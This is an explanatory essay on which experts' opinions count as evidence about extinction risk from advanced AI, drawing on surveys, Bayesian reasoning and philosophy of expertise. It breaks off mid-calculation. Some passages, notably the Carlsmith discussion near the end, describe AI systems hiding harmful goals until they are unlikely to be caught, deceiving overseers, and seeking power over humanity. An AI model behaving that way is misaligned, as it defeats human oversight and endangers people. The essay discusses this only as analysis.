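# Whose Expert Judgement Counts as Evidence on a Disputed Technology Risk

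## Why the choice of experts changes the answer

Expert judgement is the opinion of people with special training or experience on a question that records and measurements have not yet settled. Governments, courts and ordinary readers rely on it when a new technology might do serious harm and has no long history of accidents to count. The experts often disagree, so outsiders, who cannot check the technical arguments themselves, must choose whose opinion to follow. Different choices can lead to very different conclusions about the same danger.

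The dispute over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether future systems could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, and how likely that is. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and specialists give estimates of that likelihood that differ by roughly a factor of ten, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

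Even experts in the same group can disagree widely. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, a quarter of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. The median was 10%. The commentator Richard Hanania asked what a non-expert is supposed to do with numbers like these. Surveying AI researchers was also a choice, since other groups were available.

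### The reference-class problem

Choosing which experts to count resembles an old puzzle in probability theory called the reference-class problem, in which a case belongs to many groups with different statistics and nothing about the case determines which group to use. Suppose someone wants to know the chance that the 17:40 train home will be late tonight, a Friday. Across the country, 10% of trains run late. The figure is 25% for trains on this line, 40% for Friday trains on this line, and only 5% for trains with the newest engine, which the 17:40 has. The train belongs to all four groups, and no fact about it settles whether the right figure is 5%, 40% or something else.

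The English logician John Venn discussed the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, proposed a rule for it: use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. "Friday trains on this line with the new engine" is narrower than any class above, but perhaps only four such trains have ever run, too few for reliable statistics. "Friday trains on this line" and "trains with the new engine" overlap, but neither contains the other, so we can't use the rule to choose between them.

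Many philosophers thought the reference class problem arose only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of it also arise for rival accounts, including some that treat a probability as a degree of belief. He proposed making conditional probability the basic notion, such as the chance that a train is late *given* that it is a Friday train. There is then no need to find a single true probability that doesn't depend on a class, but a passenger still has to choose which condition to use.

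Anyone who asks what experts think must first say which experts. *The paradox of expert opinion*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, cites a survey of philosophers in which 70% of those who specialise in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, against 16% of all respondents. A newspaper could report either figure as what philosophers think about God. Reichenbach's rule would favour the specialists, who form the narrower class and have presumably read the most, but believers also have more reason to take up the philosophy of religion.

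The outsider is in a worse position here than with trains, because nobody can count past extinctions from technology the way a railway counts late trains. A group of experts can show only how common each opinion is among them, and inferring the size of the danger from those opinions requires a further argument.

### Four groups an outsider might ask

The obvious people to ask are specialists in the disputed risk, and the strictest test counts only those who publish research on it. *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, an essay from the British philosophy institute IAI, describes how the historian of science Naomi Oreskes applied this test to climate change. She pointed out that the public dissenters had not contributed to the peer-reviewed literature on climate, so she did not count them as climate experts, even those with doctorates and university posts in other sciences.

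For AI, that line leaves out people who work on the risk inside companies and may publish little. A looser line includes them in the same group by also counting safety specialists, people whose main work is preventing harm from advanced AI, whether or not they publish in journals. One such specialist, Evan Hubinger, works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values. He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

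The wider discipline is everyone who does research in the field that produces the technology, most of whom do not study its risks. Surveyors have to decide whom to include from so large a group, and that decision affects whose views the survey captures. Katja Grace, who runs a recurring survey of AI researchers, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 round went to everyone with findable contact details who had published in any of six leading venues. That came to around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 replied. Only about a tenth of the respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, so safety specialists could only have been a small part of the sample. Selecting people by publication venue probably also under-counts staff at the companies building the most powerful systems, because those companies now publish less in such venues, as the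 Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) noted of the following round.

Adjacent practitioners build, run or apply the technology, or work in a related industry, but do not research the disputed risk. Examples include an engineer who keeps a data centre running and a developer who builds products on another company's model. Generalist forecasters need no knowledge of the field. Organisers choose them for their accuracy on past forecasting questions, and the most accurate are called superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which reports a 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists, notes that the superforecasters' track record covers short time horizons.

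Some experts don't fit neatly into one of these groups. Eric Xing belongs to the wider discipline as a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, but also holds a doctorate in microbiology. Xing drew on biology when telling Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that an AI-designed plague would be more likely to fail than to work. Xing may know more about that step of the argument than most safety specialists do. People in the same group can also disagree. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in the same report that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, while Hubinger, who does similar work, considers the danger real.

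### One questionnaire, four answers

A survey from 2012 and 2013 shows how much the choice of group can matter. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported how four groups answered the same online questionnaire. One group had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. Another group had attended conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with broad rather than narrow abilities, and most of them did technical work. Müller and Bostrom also wrote to members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and to the 100 most cited living authors in the field.

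All respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point. The term meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
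|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| General AI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI researchers | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 18% |

A survey of only the Oxford audience would have produced an estimate of 24%, four times the 6% from a survey of only the Greek researchers, even though both groups answered an identically worded question on the same web page.

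The combined 18% depends heavily on who replied. The Oxford audience made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of the answers, while the Greek researchers made up almost half of the people invited but 15% of the answers. Weighting each group's average by its number of invitations would give a combined figure of about 12%, and weighting the four groups equally would give 14%. None of these figures is the definitive expert view, because each reflects a different mix of the four groups.

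It is not obvious why the groups differed. They disagreed little about timing. The median year by which respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 for the Oxford audience, 2048 for the Thessaloniki audience and 2050 for the other two groups. Expectations of what would follow explain a little more. The Oxford audience gave a median chance of 90% that machines would far surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level, against 50% among the most cited authors, and people who expect far more powerful machines might well expect more extreme results. The Oxford audience also gave "extremely good" a probability of 28%, more than the most cited authors did. But these expectations do not explain why the Thessaloniki audience put three times as much probability on catastrophe as the Greek researchers did, since the two groups gave similar answers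 to the 30-year question, at 60% and 55%.

Müller and Bostrom described the split as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That is hard to reconcile with their remark that the vast majority of the Oxford audience did technical work. Both of the more worried groups had attended conferences that the surveyors had organised or hosted, so they knew who was asking. Training, prior interest in the subject and acquaintance with the surveyors could each have contributed to the split, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

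Refusals may also have affected the results. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote speech in Thessaloniki, declined, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check for bias from missing replies, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. The three answers did not suggest that sceptics about timing had stayed away, but three is a very small number, and the comparison covered only dates, not danger. The groups were also so small that one Greek respondent moving from 0% to 100% would have shifted that group's average by almost four percentage points.

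These answers date from well before today's AI systems and are no guide to what any of these groups would say now. They were also conditional on the machines being built, with no deadline for the harm, so even at the time 8% was not the most cited authors' estimate of the overall chance of catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) places the survey among similar ones and lists skewed samples and sensitivity to wording as known weaknesses of the method. Experts already disagreed in the early 1970s, when a poll cited by Müller and Bostrom asked 67 British and American computer scientists about machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered that question thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

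### Knowledge, evidence and authority

People arguing about experts often confuse three questions: who knows most, whose opinion is the best evidence for an outsider, and who should decide what to do.

An expert can know a great deal about a subject and still give an opinion that is poor evidence. A used-car dealer may know more about a particular car than anyone else, but will recommend it whether or not the gearbox is failing, so the buyer learns almost nothing from the recommendation. The buyer may learn much more from a mechanic who has spent twenty minutes inspecting the car. The same point applies to AI specialists, even if they do not resemble car dealers. The question of which experts to ask is therefore about how much an outsider can learn from their opinions.

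Knowing best does not by itself give someone the right to decide. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) called the step from "this person knows best what should be done" to "this person should be in charge" the "expert/boss fallacy". Estlund noted that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others about political questions, but reasonable people disagree about who they are, and Estlund holds that nobody may claim authority over others on a ground those others can reasonably reject. This position is contested, and *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) criticises it ("epistocracy" is rule by those who know). But evidence and authority can be separated without accepting Estlund's whole theory, since a patient can believe the surgeon's estimate of the odds and still refuse the operation.

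Surveys of AI researchers often mix estimates of risk with opinions about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That opinion rests partly on how likely the researchers think harm is, and partly on how they weigh the harm against the benefits, where their training gives them no special standing. One reader of Hanania's post argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy. If so, even a large disagreement among experts about the risk might change little about what to do.

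Some low estimates of the risk probably assume that governments will step in before the worst happens. Anyone who cites those estimates as a reason for governments not to step in has misread them.

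## When a group's opinion is evidence

An expert's warning is evidence of danger only if the expert would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of hearing the warning if the risk is real by the probability of hearing it if the risk is not real.

### What one opinion is worth

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new technology carries a serious risk. In one group of experts, 60% would call the risk serious if it were real, and 20% would call it serious even if it were not. The outsider asks one member at random, who says the risk is serious. That answer has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3.

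At the outsider's starting estimate of 10%, 100 out of 1,000 technologies like this one would be dangerous. Asking one expert about each would produce 60 correct warnings, along with 180 false alarms about the 900 safe ones. Since 60 of the 240 warnings are correct, a warning should raise the outsider's estimate to 25%. Multiplying odds gives the same result more quickly. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 25%.

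In a second group, 90% of members would call the risk serious if it were real, and 80% would do so if it were not. Across the same 1,000 technologies, a member of this group would give 90 correct warnings and 720 false alarms, so a warning raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to only about 11%. A reporter who phoned ten members would hear about nine warnings if the danger were real and about eight if it were not. The reporter could fairly write "Experts nearly unanimous" in either case, so the headline should hardly change readers' minds.

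Reassurance from this second group is much stronger evidence than its warnings. A member calls the risk minor 10% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not. That ratio of one half lowers the outsider's probability that the risk is real from 10% to about 5%. People who would dismiss almost any risk provide little information when they offer reassurance, but an outsider should take notice when one of them is worried.

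### How many experts a survey really contains

Collecting more opinions can make up for the weakness of each one, but only if their errors are at least partly independent. If members of the first group make their mistakes independently, five warnings in a row have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, and raise the outsider's estimate from 10% to 96%. If all five repeated the same report, the ratio is still 3 and the estimate rises only to 25%.

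Most groups fall somewhere in between, and for numerical estimates there is a standard formula for where. Think of each expert's estimate as the truth plus an error. Part of the error is common to the whole group and part is peculiar to that expert. Averaging many estimates makes the peculiar parts cancel out, but leaves the common part untouched. If every pair of experts has errors correlated at ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the average of *n* experts is as accurate as the average of

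n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

experts with unrelated errors. The formula comes from comparing variances, the usual measure of spread. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* correlated experts has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of *m* independent experts has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent judgements.

| Experts asked | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
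|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

A thousand experts whose judgements are correlated at only 0.1 are worth about ten independent experts. However large the group gets, it is never worth more than 1/ρ independent experts, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 AI survey would be worth 9.97 independent experts, barely more than a thousand researchers would be. The 72 people from the Oxford conferences in the 2012–13 survey would be worth 8.9 and the 26 Greek researchers 7.4, a much smaller difference than the one in their numbers.

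Asking a different kind of expert helps more than asking more of the same kind. If the errors of a group's members correlate at 0.1, a hundred members give about as much evidence as nine independent experts. Fifty members from each of two such groups give about as much as seventeen, provided the two groups' errors are unrelated.

The 0.1 here is only an illustration. Measuring the real figure would take many past cases in which the right answer later became known, and there are no such cases for human extinction. It can't be estimated from the spread of survey answers either, because the spread reflects only the part of each expert's error that the others don't share. If everyone in a group overestimates the danger by the same amount, their answers still cluster and the survey looks precise. The formula also assumes that all experts are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated,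 but real disciplines have schools and cliques. I would treat the formula more as a warning about large samples than as a tool for calculation.

### Whether followers add weight

Philosophers disagree about whether an expert who merely follows another adds any evidence. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) argued that such an expert often adds none, and gave a proof. If experts X and Y both assert a claim, the likelihood ratio for hearing both is the ratio for X alone multiplied by a second ratio, which is the probability that Y agrees with X when the claim is true divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when it is false.

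If Y is a blind follower, Y agrees with X whether or not the claim is true, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. The disciples are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Even if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, Y adds nothing as long as the percentage is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". X from the first group above has a ratio of 3. If Y agrees with X's warnings 80% of the time when the risk is real and 60% of the time when it is not, Y's agreement has a ratio of 1.33, and the pair together have a ratio of 4. That raises the outsider's probability from 10% to 31%. A fully independent colleague would have raised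 it to 50%.

Y's agreement can carry that extra weight even if Y has talked to X. Y might run a separate experiment, or might listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X had missed, and agree only after answering them. Either way, Y had a chance of catching X's mistake. Goldman thinks outsiders can often presume that scientists do some of this checking, because they are supposed to criticise each other. But when experts disagree, he denies that the larger side automatically deserves more trust, because a smaller group can be more reliable and more independent. For example, he would not advise a novice to switch to creationism if creationists came to outnumber evolutionary biologists.

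Coady's *When experts disagree* (2007) rejected the principle behind this argument and offered a qualified defence of treating the number of people who hold a view as evidence. His main idea is that people can be good at recognising expertise they lack. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language review of the debate by Alves and Posselt, describes his example of a weather forecaster whom other sensible people trust because they know the forecaster's record. These people may be bad at meteorology but good at judging meteorologists, so their agreement should raise an outsider's confidence.

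Coady applied the idea to climate change. Suppose most climate scientists who accept human-caused warming took the view from a few colleagues, while most of the dissenters had studied the evidence themselves. Alexandra (2014) explains in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, that on Coady's argument a layperson should still side with the majority, because climate scientists know which of their colleagues to trust.

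A numerical example helps show how much of this Goldman could accept. Suppose cold and mild weather are equally likely tomorrow, and a forecaster predicts cold. The outsider thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be skilled, and right 90% of the time, or guessing, and right 50% of the time. The prediction therefore makes cold weather 70% likely. A neighbour who knows no meteorology, but can always tell a skilled forecaster from a guesser, then repeats the prediction. The outsider now knows that the forecaster is skilled, so the probability of cold weather rises to 90%.

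The neighbour has added a good deal of evidence, as Coady says. But the case also meets Goldman's own condition for adding weight, because this neighbour would repeat 64% of the forecaster's true predictions of cold and only 17% of the false ones. The difference arises because false predictions come mostly from guessers. However good neighbours are at judging forecasters, no number of them can push the figure past 90%, because none of them has looked at the sky.

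How well people judge a source also varies. Alexandra finds Coady persuasive on experts but not on rumours. Coady's similar argument for rumours is that people tend to pass on what they find plausible, so a widespread rumour has survived many checks. Alexandra replies that a group with shared false beliefs will find false rumours plausible. Workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but the people who hear them have a stake in the truth and some can check it. An AI researcher who defers to a safety specialist can similarly check the specialist's technical work, but cannot check the specialist's record on extinction. The deference is therefore better evidence for the technical claims than for the overall probability of extinction.

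The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady in 2013. She argued that even complete reliance on someone else can involve judgement, because a person can assess the source, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already know. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with two food analysts who disagree about whether a pizza contained gluten. A third analyst did not see the test, but knows one of the two well and sides with her. Lackey would count the third opinion as additional support. In her view, a true parrot, who would repeat anything, adds no support because such a person is too irrational to count as the others' equal.

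Barnett replied in *Belief Dependence* with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people tell the sex of chickens from how the birds strut. One woman, Dawn, goes by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An outsider should think the two answers equally likely, because the millions have all applied the same method to the same chicken.

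On Barnett's account, how much experts' agreement counts as evidence depends on whether an outsider could have predicted it in advance. If the outsider could have predicted one expert's opinion with certainty from another's, the two opinions together count as only one. This also handles Lackey's cases. Learning that the third analyst trusts her colleague is evidence that the colleague is good, but once the outsider knows about that trust, hearing the third analyst repeat the result adds no further evidence.

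I think Barnett has the stronger argument. His example matters for technology risks because it doesn't require the chicken-sexers to have met. Two AI researchers on different continents who reach the same conclusion from the same published argument are in the same position, and both are wrong if the argument is flawed.

Agreement alone doesn't prove this kind of dependence, though. As Barnett points out, two people who are each right five times out of six will agree at least two-thirds of the time, because they are both usually right. Agreement is worrying when it would have happened even if the claim were false.

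### When disagreement strengthens a consensus

Experts can agree because of knowledge or conformity, so an outsider needs a way to tell which. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, suggests looking at what the same experts disagree about. If they agree on one theory but argue over others in the same field, they probably aren't just following a leader or each other, because conformists would have agreed on the other theories too. Their disagreement is therefore a reason to think that their evidence justifies the theory they agree on.

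The argument works if experts are more likely to disagree on neighbouring questions when their shared theory is justified than when it is not. Dellsén thinks this is usually a reasonable assumption, since a field that accepts unjustified theories probably agrees easily on other questions as well. The assumption can fail if a field tolerates disagreement over details but punishes doubts about its central doctrine. Disagreement over details would then be little evidence that the doctrine is justified. Dellsén answers that this explanation of the experts' agreement is more complicated and so less likely, other things being equal, but an outsider who knows that a field punishes such doubts should prefer it.

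Scientists have sometimes hidden their disagreements for fear of losing the public's trust. Dellsén cites a panel of geneticists that reported to the US government's scientific advisers in 1956 on the effects of atomic radiation. The panel published its agreement on the main questions but withheld how much its members disagreed on related ones, including how to do the calculations. If Dellsén is right, disclosing those disagreements should have made the panel's shared conclusions more believable.

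A small amount of dissent on the main claim can also strengthen the evidence. About 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are partly responsible for recent warming, and Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that for a layperson a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. One reason this can happen is that in a field where dissent ends careers, everyone would endorse the theory whether or not it was true, so their unanimity would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The presence of a few dissenters suggests that the other 97% could have disagreed too.

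Disagreement can strengthen a consensus only where one already exists. Dellsén counts something as a consensus only when all or nearly all the experts hold very similar views on it. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 differed so widely on the chance of an extinction-level outcome that they had no consensus figure.

Dellsén has also proved that agreement is better evidence when it comes from a more independent panel of experts, provided that two panels are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true and their members are individually equally likely to accept it. Members of the less independent panel influence each other more, so they agree more often overall. The extra agreement must be on false claims, because the panels agree equally often on true ones. Suppose that out of 50 true claims and 50 false ones, both panels unanimously accept 40 of the true ones, but the more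 independent panel accepts 5 false ones and the other accepts 20. A unanimous verdict is then right 89% of the time from the more independent panel and 67% of the time from the other.

Experts can still consider their colleagues' views in private. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén compares an expert to a doctor giving a second opinion, who sets the first doctor's diagnosis aside and reports what the symptoms and tests suggest. The doctor may well believe something different after considering both diagnoses. Surveys that ask AI researchers what they believe collect beliefs of this kind, which already include whatever the researchers picked up from each other. A drawback of independence is that experts who set each other's views aside may take longer to agree.

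### What else to find out about a group

An outsider needs to know how much a group's opinion depends on whether the risk is real. The Oxford audience in the 2012–13 survey put the chance of catastrophe at 24%. If they would have said 22% about machines that later proved harmless, their figure is almost worthless as a warning. Likewise, the Greek researchers' 6% is almost worthless as reassurance if they would have said 7% about machines that later proved catastrophic. The survey doesn't include these hypothetical answers, so an outsider has to estimate them from other evidence, such as whether members of the group have examined other alleged dangers and called them minor. The outsider also has to consider who joins the group, since people who think a risk is negligible seldom make a career of studying it.

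It also matters what the group's members share. A shared employer or conference is easy to see. Shared arguments are harder to spot and probably matter more, so it helps to ask experts what persuaded them and whether they held the view before they knew what their colleagues thought. If forty researchers all name the same book, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to forty, and an outsider may learn more by reading the book.

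## What someone must know to judge a technology risk

Someone can know how a technology works without knowing how much harm it will do. An engineer who designs car engines, for example, may have no idea how many people will die on the roads next year, because that number also depends on drivers, speed limits and hospitals.

AI has the same gap. A machine-learning researcher may know how to train a model that writes better code. Whether such models could end human control over the future depends partly on technical facts, but also on what companies choose to build, how well people can defend computer networks, and how governments react to early accidents.

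### What counts as expertise

Goldman defines experts as people who know more about a subject than others do, hold a substantial body of true beliefs about it, and have the skill to work out true answers to new questions. He separates a field's primary questions, such as whether advanced AI will cause an extinction-level outcome, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. He calls someone who knows only the answers to secondary questions an expert in the weak sense.

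A person with weak expertise has studied a debate and can describe both sides accurately, which outsiders can often check. Strong expertise also requires being largely right about the primary questions. If one well-read specialist is sure that AI will end in disaster and another is sure it won't, at most one of them has strong expertise, and nobody can yet tell which.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. A journalist who has covered chip factories for twenty years might be able to discuss a production fault with the engineers but not fix it.

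Great ability in one field does not give someone even interactional expertise in another. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls recording a three-hour conversation, never released, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Gowers is one of the world's best-known mathematicians, but he now thinks he offered little beyond the objections that occur to every newcomer. He describes the debate as layered, with first objections at the bottom, then the standard replies, then answers to those replies.

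### How an outsider can choose between experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: each side's arguments, how many other experts agree with it, what other experts think of its competence, its interests and biases, and its past record.

A novice usually can't check the technical premises of an expert's argument, but can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, although Goldman warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. An expert on either side who repeats an argument from Gowers's bottom layer without mentioning the standard reply probably hasn't studied the dispute.

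Agreement among experts adds weight only if they are at least partly independent of one another. Qualifications are a form of approval by other experts, so they cover only what those experts could examine. A doctorate in machine learning shows that established researchers approved of someone's work in that field. It doesn't show that the person can predict extinctions correctly, because no university can examine candidates on that.

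To illustrate how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who funded a study, but a bias shared by a whole field is much harder to notice.

Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence for judging them. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know whether the astronomers were right. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Forecasting records on shorter-term questions are only a partial substitute.

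### Experience without feedback

People who have worked near a danger for years often develop strong intuitions about it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions fail, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that feedback must be immediate and accurate.

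Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Share traders fail the first condition because a share's price already reflects any public information that could predict it.

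No group meets the second condition for human extinction, since nobody has seen it happen. Long experience of smaller events may not be enough. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose steel supports had lost their heat shielding. The firefighters knew a great deal about fires, but had never had a chance to learn how that one would behave.

Experts on AI do get feedback on smaller questions. A machine-learning researcher soon finds out whether a change in training improved a model, and a security engineer may find out whether an intruder got in. Kahneman and Klein believe that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise." Auditors, for example, may judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. So a researcher's hunch that a training run will fail deserves more trust than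 their hunch that humanity will survive.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

The way AI could mislead people who work with it is different. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a system with harmful goals might behave well long after its release, because acting on them would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught. Its engineers would then have years of reassuring experience. Safety specialists might instead overestimate the risk, since people who design tests to provoke bad behaviour see a lot of it.

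All this is a reason to distrust intuitions about whether extinction is likely or unlikely, even when people feel certain of them. It's a much weaker reason to distrust explicit arguments. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried, and other engineers can check the calculation.

### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases, but medical researchers who tested the idea found no such effect. Ballantyne (2018) uses Pauling to illustrate what he calls epistemic trespassing, in which experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or skills to judge well.

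Trespassing is easy to miss when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized". *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, an online essay on Ballantyne's paper, gives the example of how best to move America's electricity grids to renewable energy. Answering that question takes both engineering and climate science, so a specialist in only one of them trespasses by giving a confident answer to the whole question.

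Extinction from AI is also a hybridized question. A machine-learning researcher has the expertise to say that a model could learn to deceive its overseers, but is trespassing when predicting that governments will fail to agree on a slowdown, unless he or she has also studied international politics. A political scientist who confidently assumes that AI systems will never make long-term plans is also trespassing. By this standard, almost everyone who gives a confident probability of extinction is trespassing, including many safety specialists, so the charge doesn't justify dismissing only one side.

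Ballantyne considers three defences that experts might offer for judging a question in another field: that field has nothing relevant to contribute, their own evidence settles the question, or their skills transfer. He thinks each seldom succeeds. Mathematicians who comment on AI usually need the third. Gowers says he is no expert on the risk, but he agrees with a colleague that mathematicians have the right sort of training to contribute.

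Skills do sometimes transfer. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which schoolboys fired a BB gun at an underwater target, some of them after learning how water bends light. When the experimenters moved the target to a different depth, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it, because the same principle applied. Mathematical training probably helps in the same way with checking whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. That training is not enough to tell whether the premises are true, and Ballantyne stresses that a trespasser with the right skills may still lack the other field's evidence.

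An open letter from mathematicians to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, contains both kinds of claim. According to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*, 42 fellows and foreign members signed it on 16 September 2026, and the total later rose to almost 200. They wrote that AI models now match the top human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, which few people are better placed to judge. They then inferred that the models are very likely to be as strong in other technical areas, including cybersecurity and the development of biological agents.

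That inference takes the signatories outside their field, but people who work in those areas have similar worries. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expects AI to give hackers a temporary advantage over defenders. It also reports that Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, warned that AI tools could reduce the time and skill needed to make dangerous pathogens. Their views support the letter's claim about dangerous abilities, though neither was estimating the chance of extinction.

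The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, who put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said too little is known to make any estimate.

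Whether the three professors were judging outside their expertise depends on what they have studied, not on their job titles. A mathematician who has read about AI risk for ten years may know more about it than a computer scientist who has never looked into it. If the professors were relying on mathematical skill alone, their figures deserve little weight. They also work at the same university, so their three answers may be worth little more than one. Computer scientists can be much less worried. *Svensk professor om AI-risken*, published by Dagens PS, reports that Fredrik Heintz, a professor of computer science at Linköping University, called the risk low but impossible to rule out.

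Ballantyne would probably most approve of the people who declined to give a number, since he advises trespassers either to acquire the missing expertise or to stop holding confident answers. Other philosophers are more permissive. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how and to whom to defer. A blog post titled *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne neglects the benefits of trespassing and never settles who decides which field a question belongs to. The second objection is strong for questions about extinction, because no discipline has shown that it can answer them.

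### Dividing the question among experts

Ballantyne also suggests that experts can limit themselves to the part of a question that belongs to their own field. They can also make conditional claims, such as "if the engineers are right that this is possible, companies will build it." Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shows how this could work for AI. It divides one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith did not assign the premises to professions, so the last column is only a suggestion.

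| Premise | Probability | Who might know most |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion | 65% | Hardware engineers, machine-learning researchers |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economists, people who run AI businesses |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | Learning theorists, safety specialists |
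| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Security specialists, regulators |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Security specialists, political scientists |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Moral philosophers |

Multiplying the six gives

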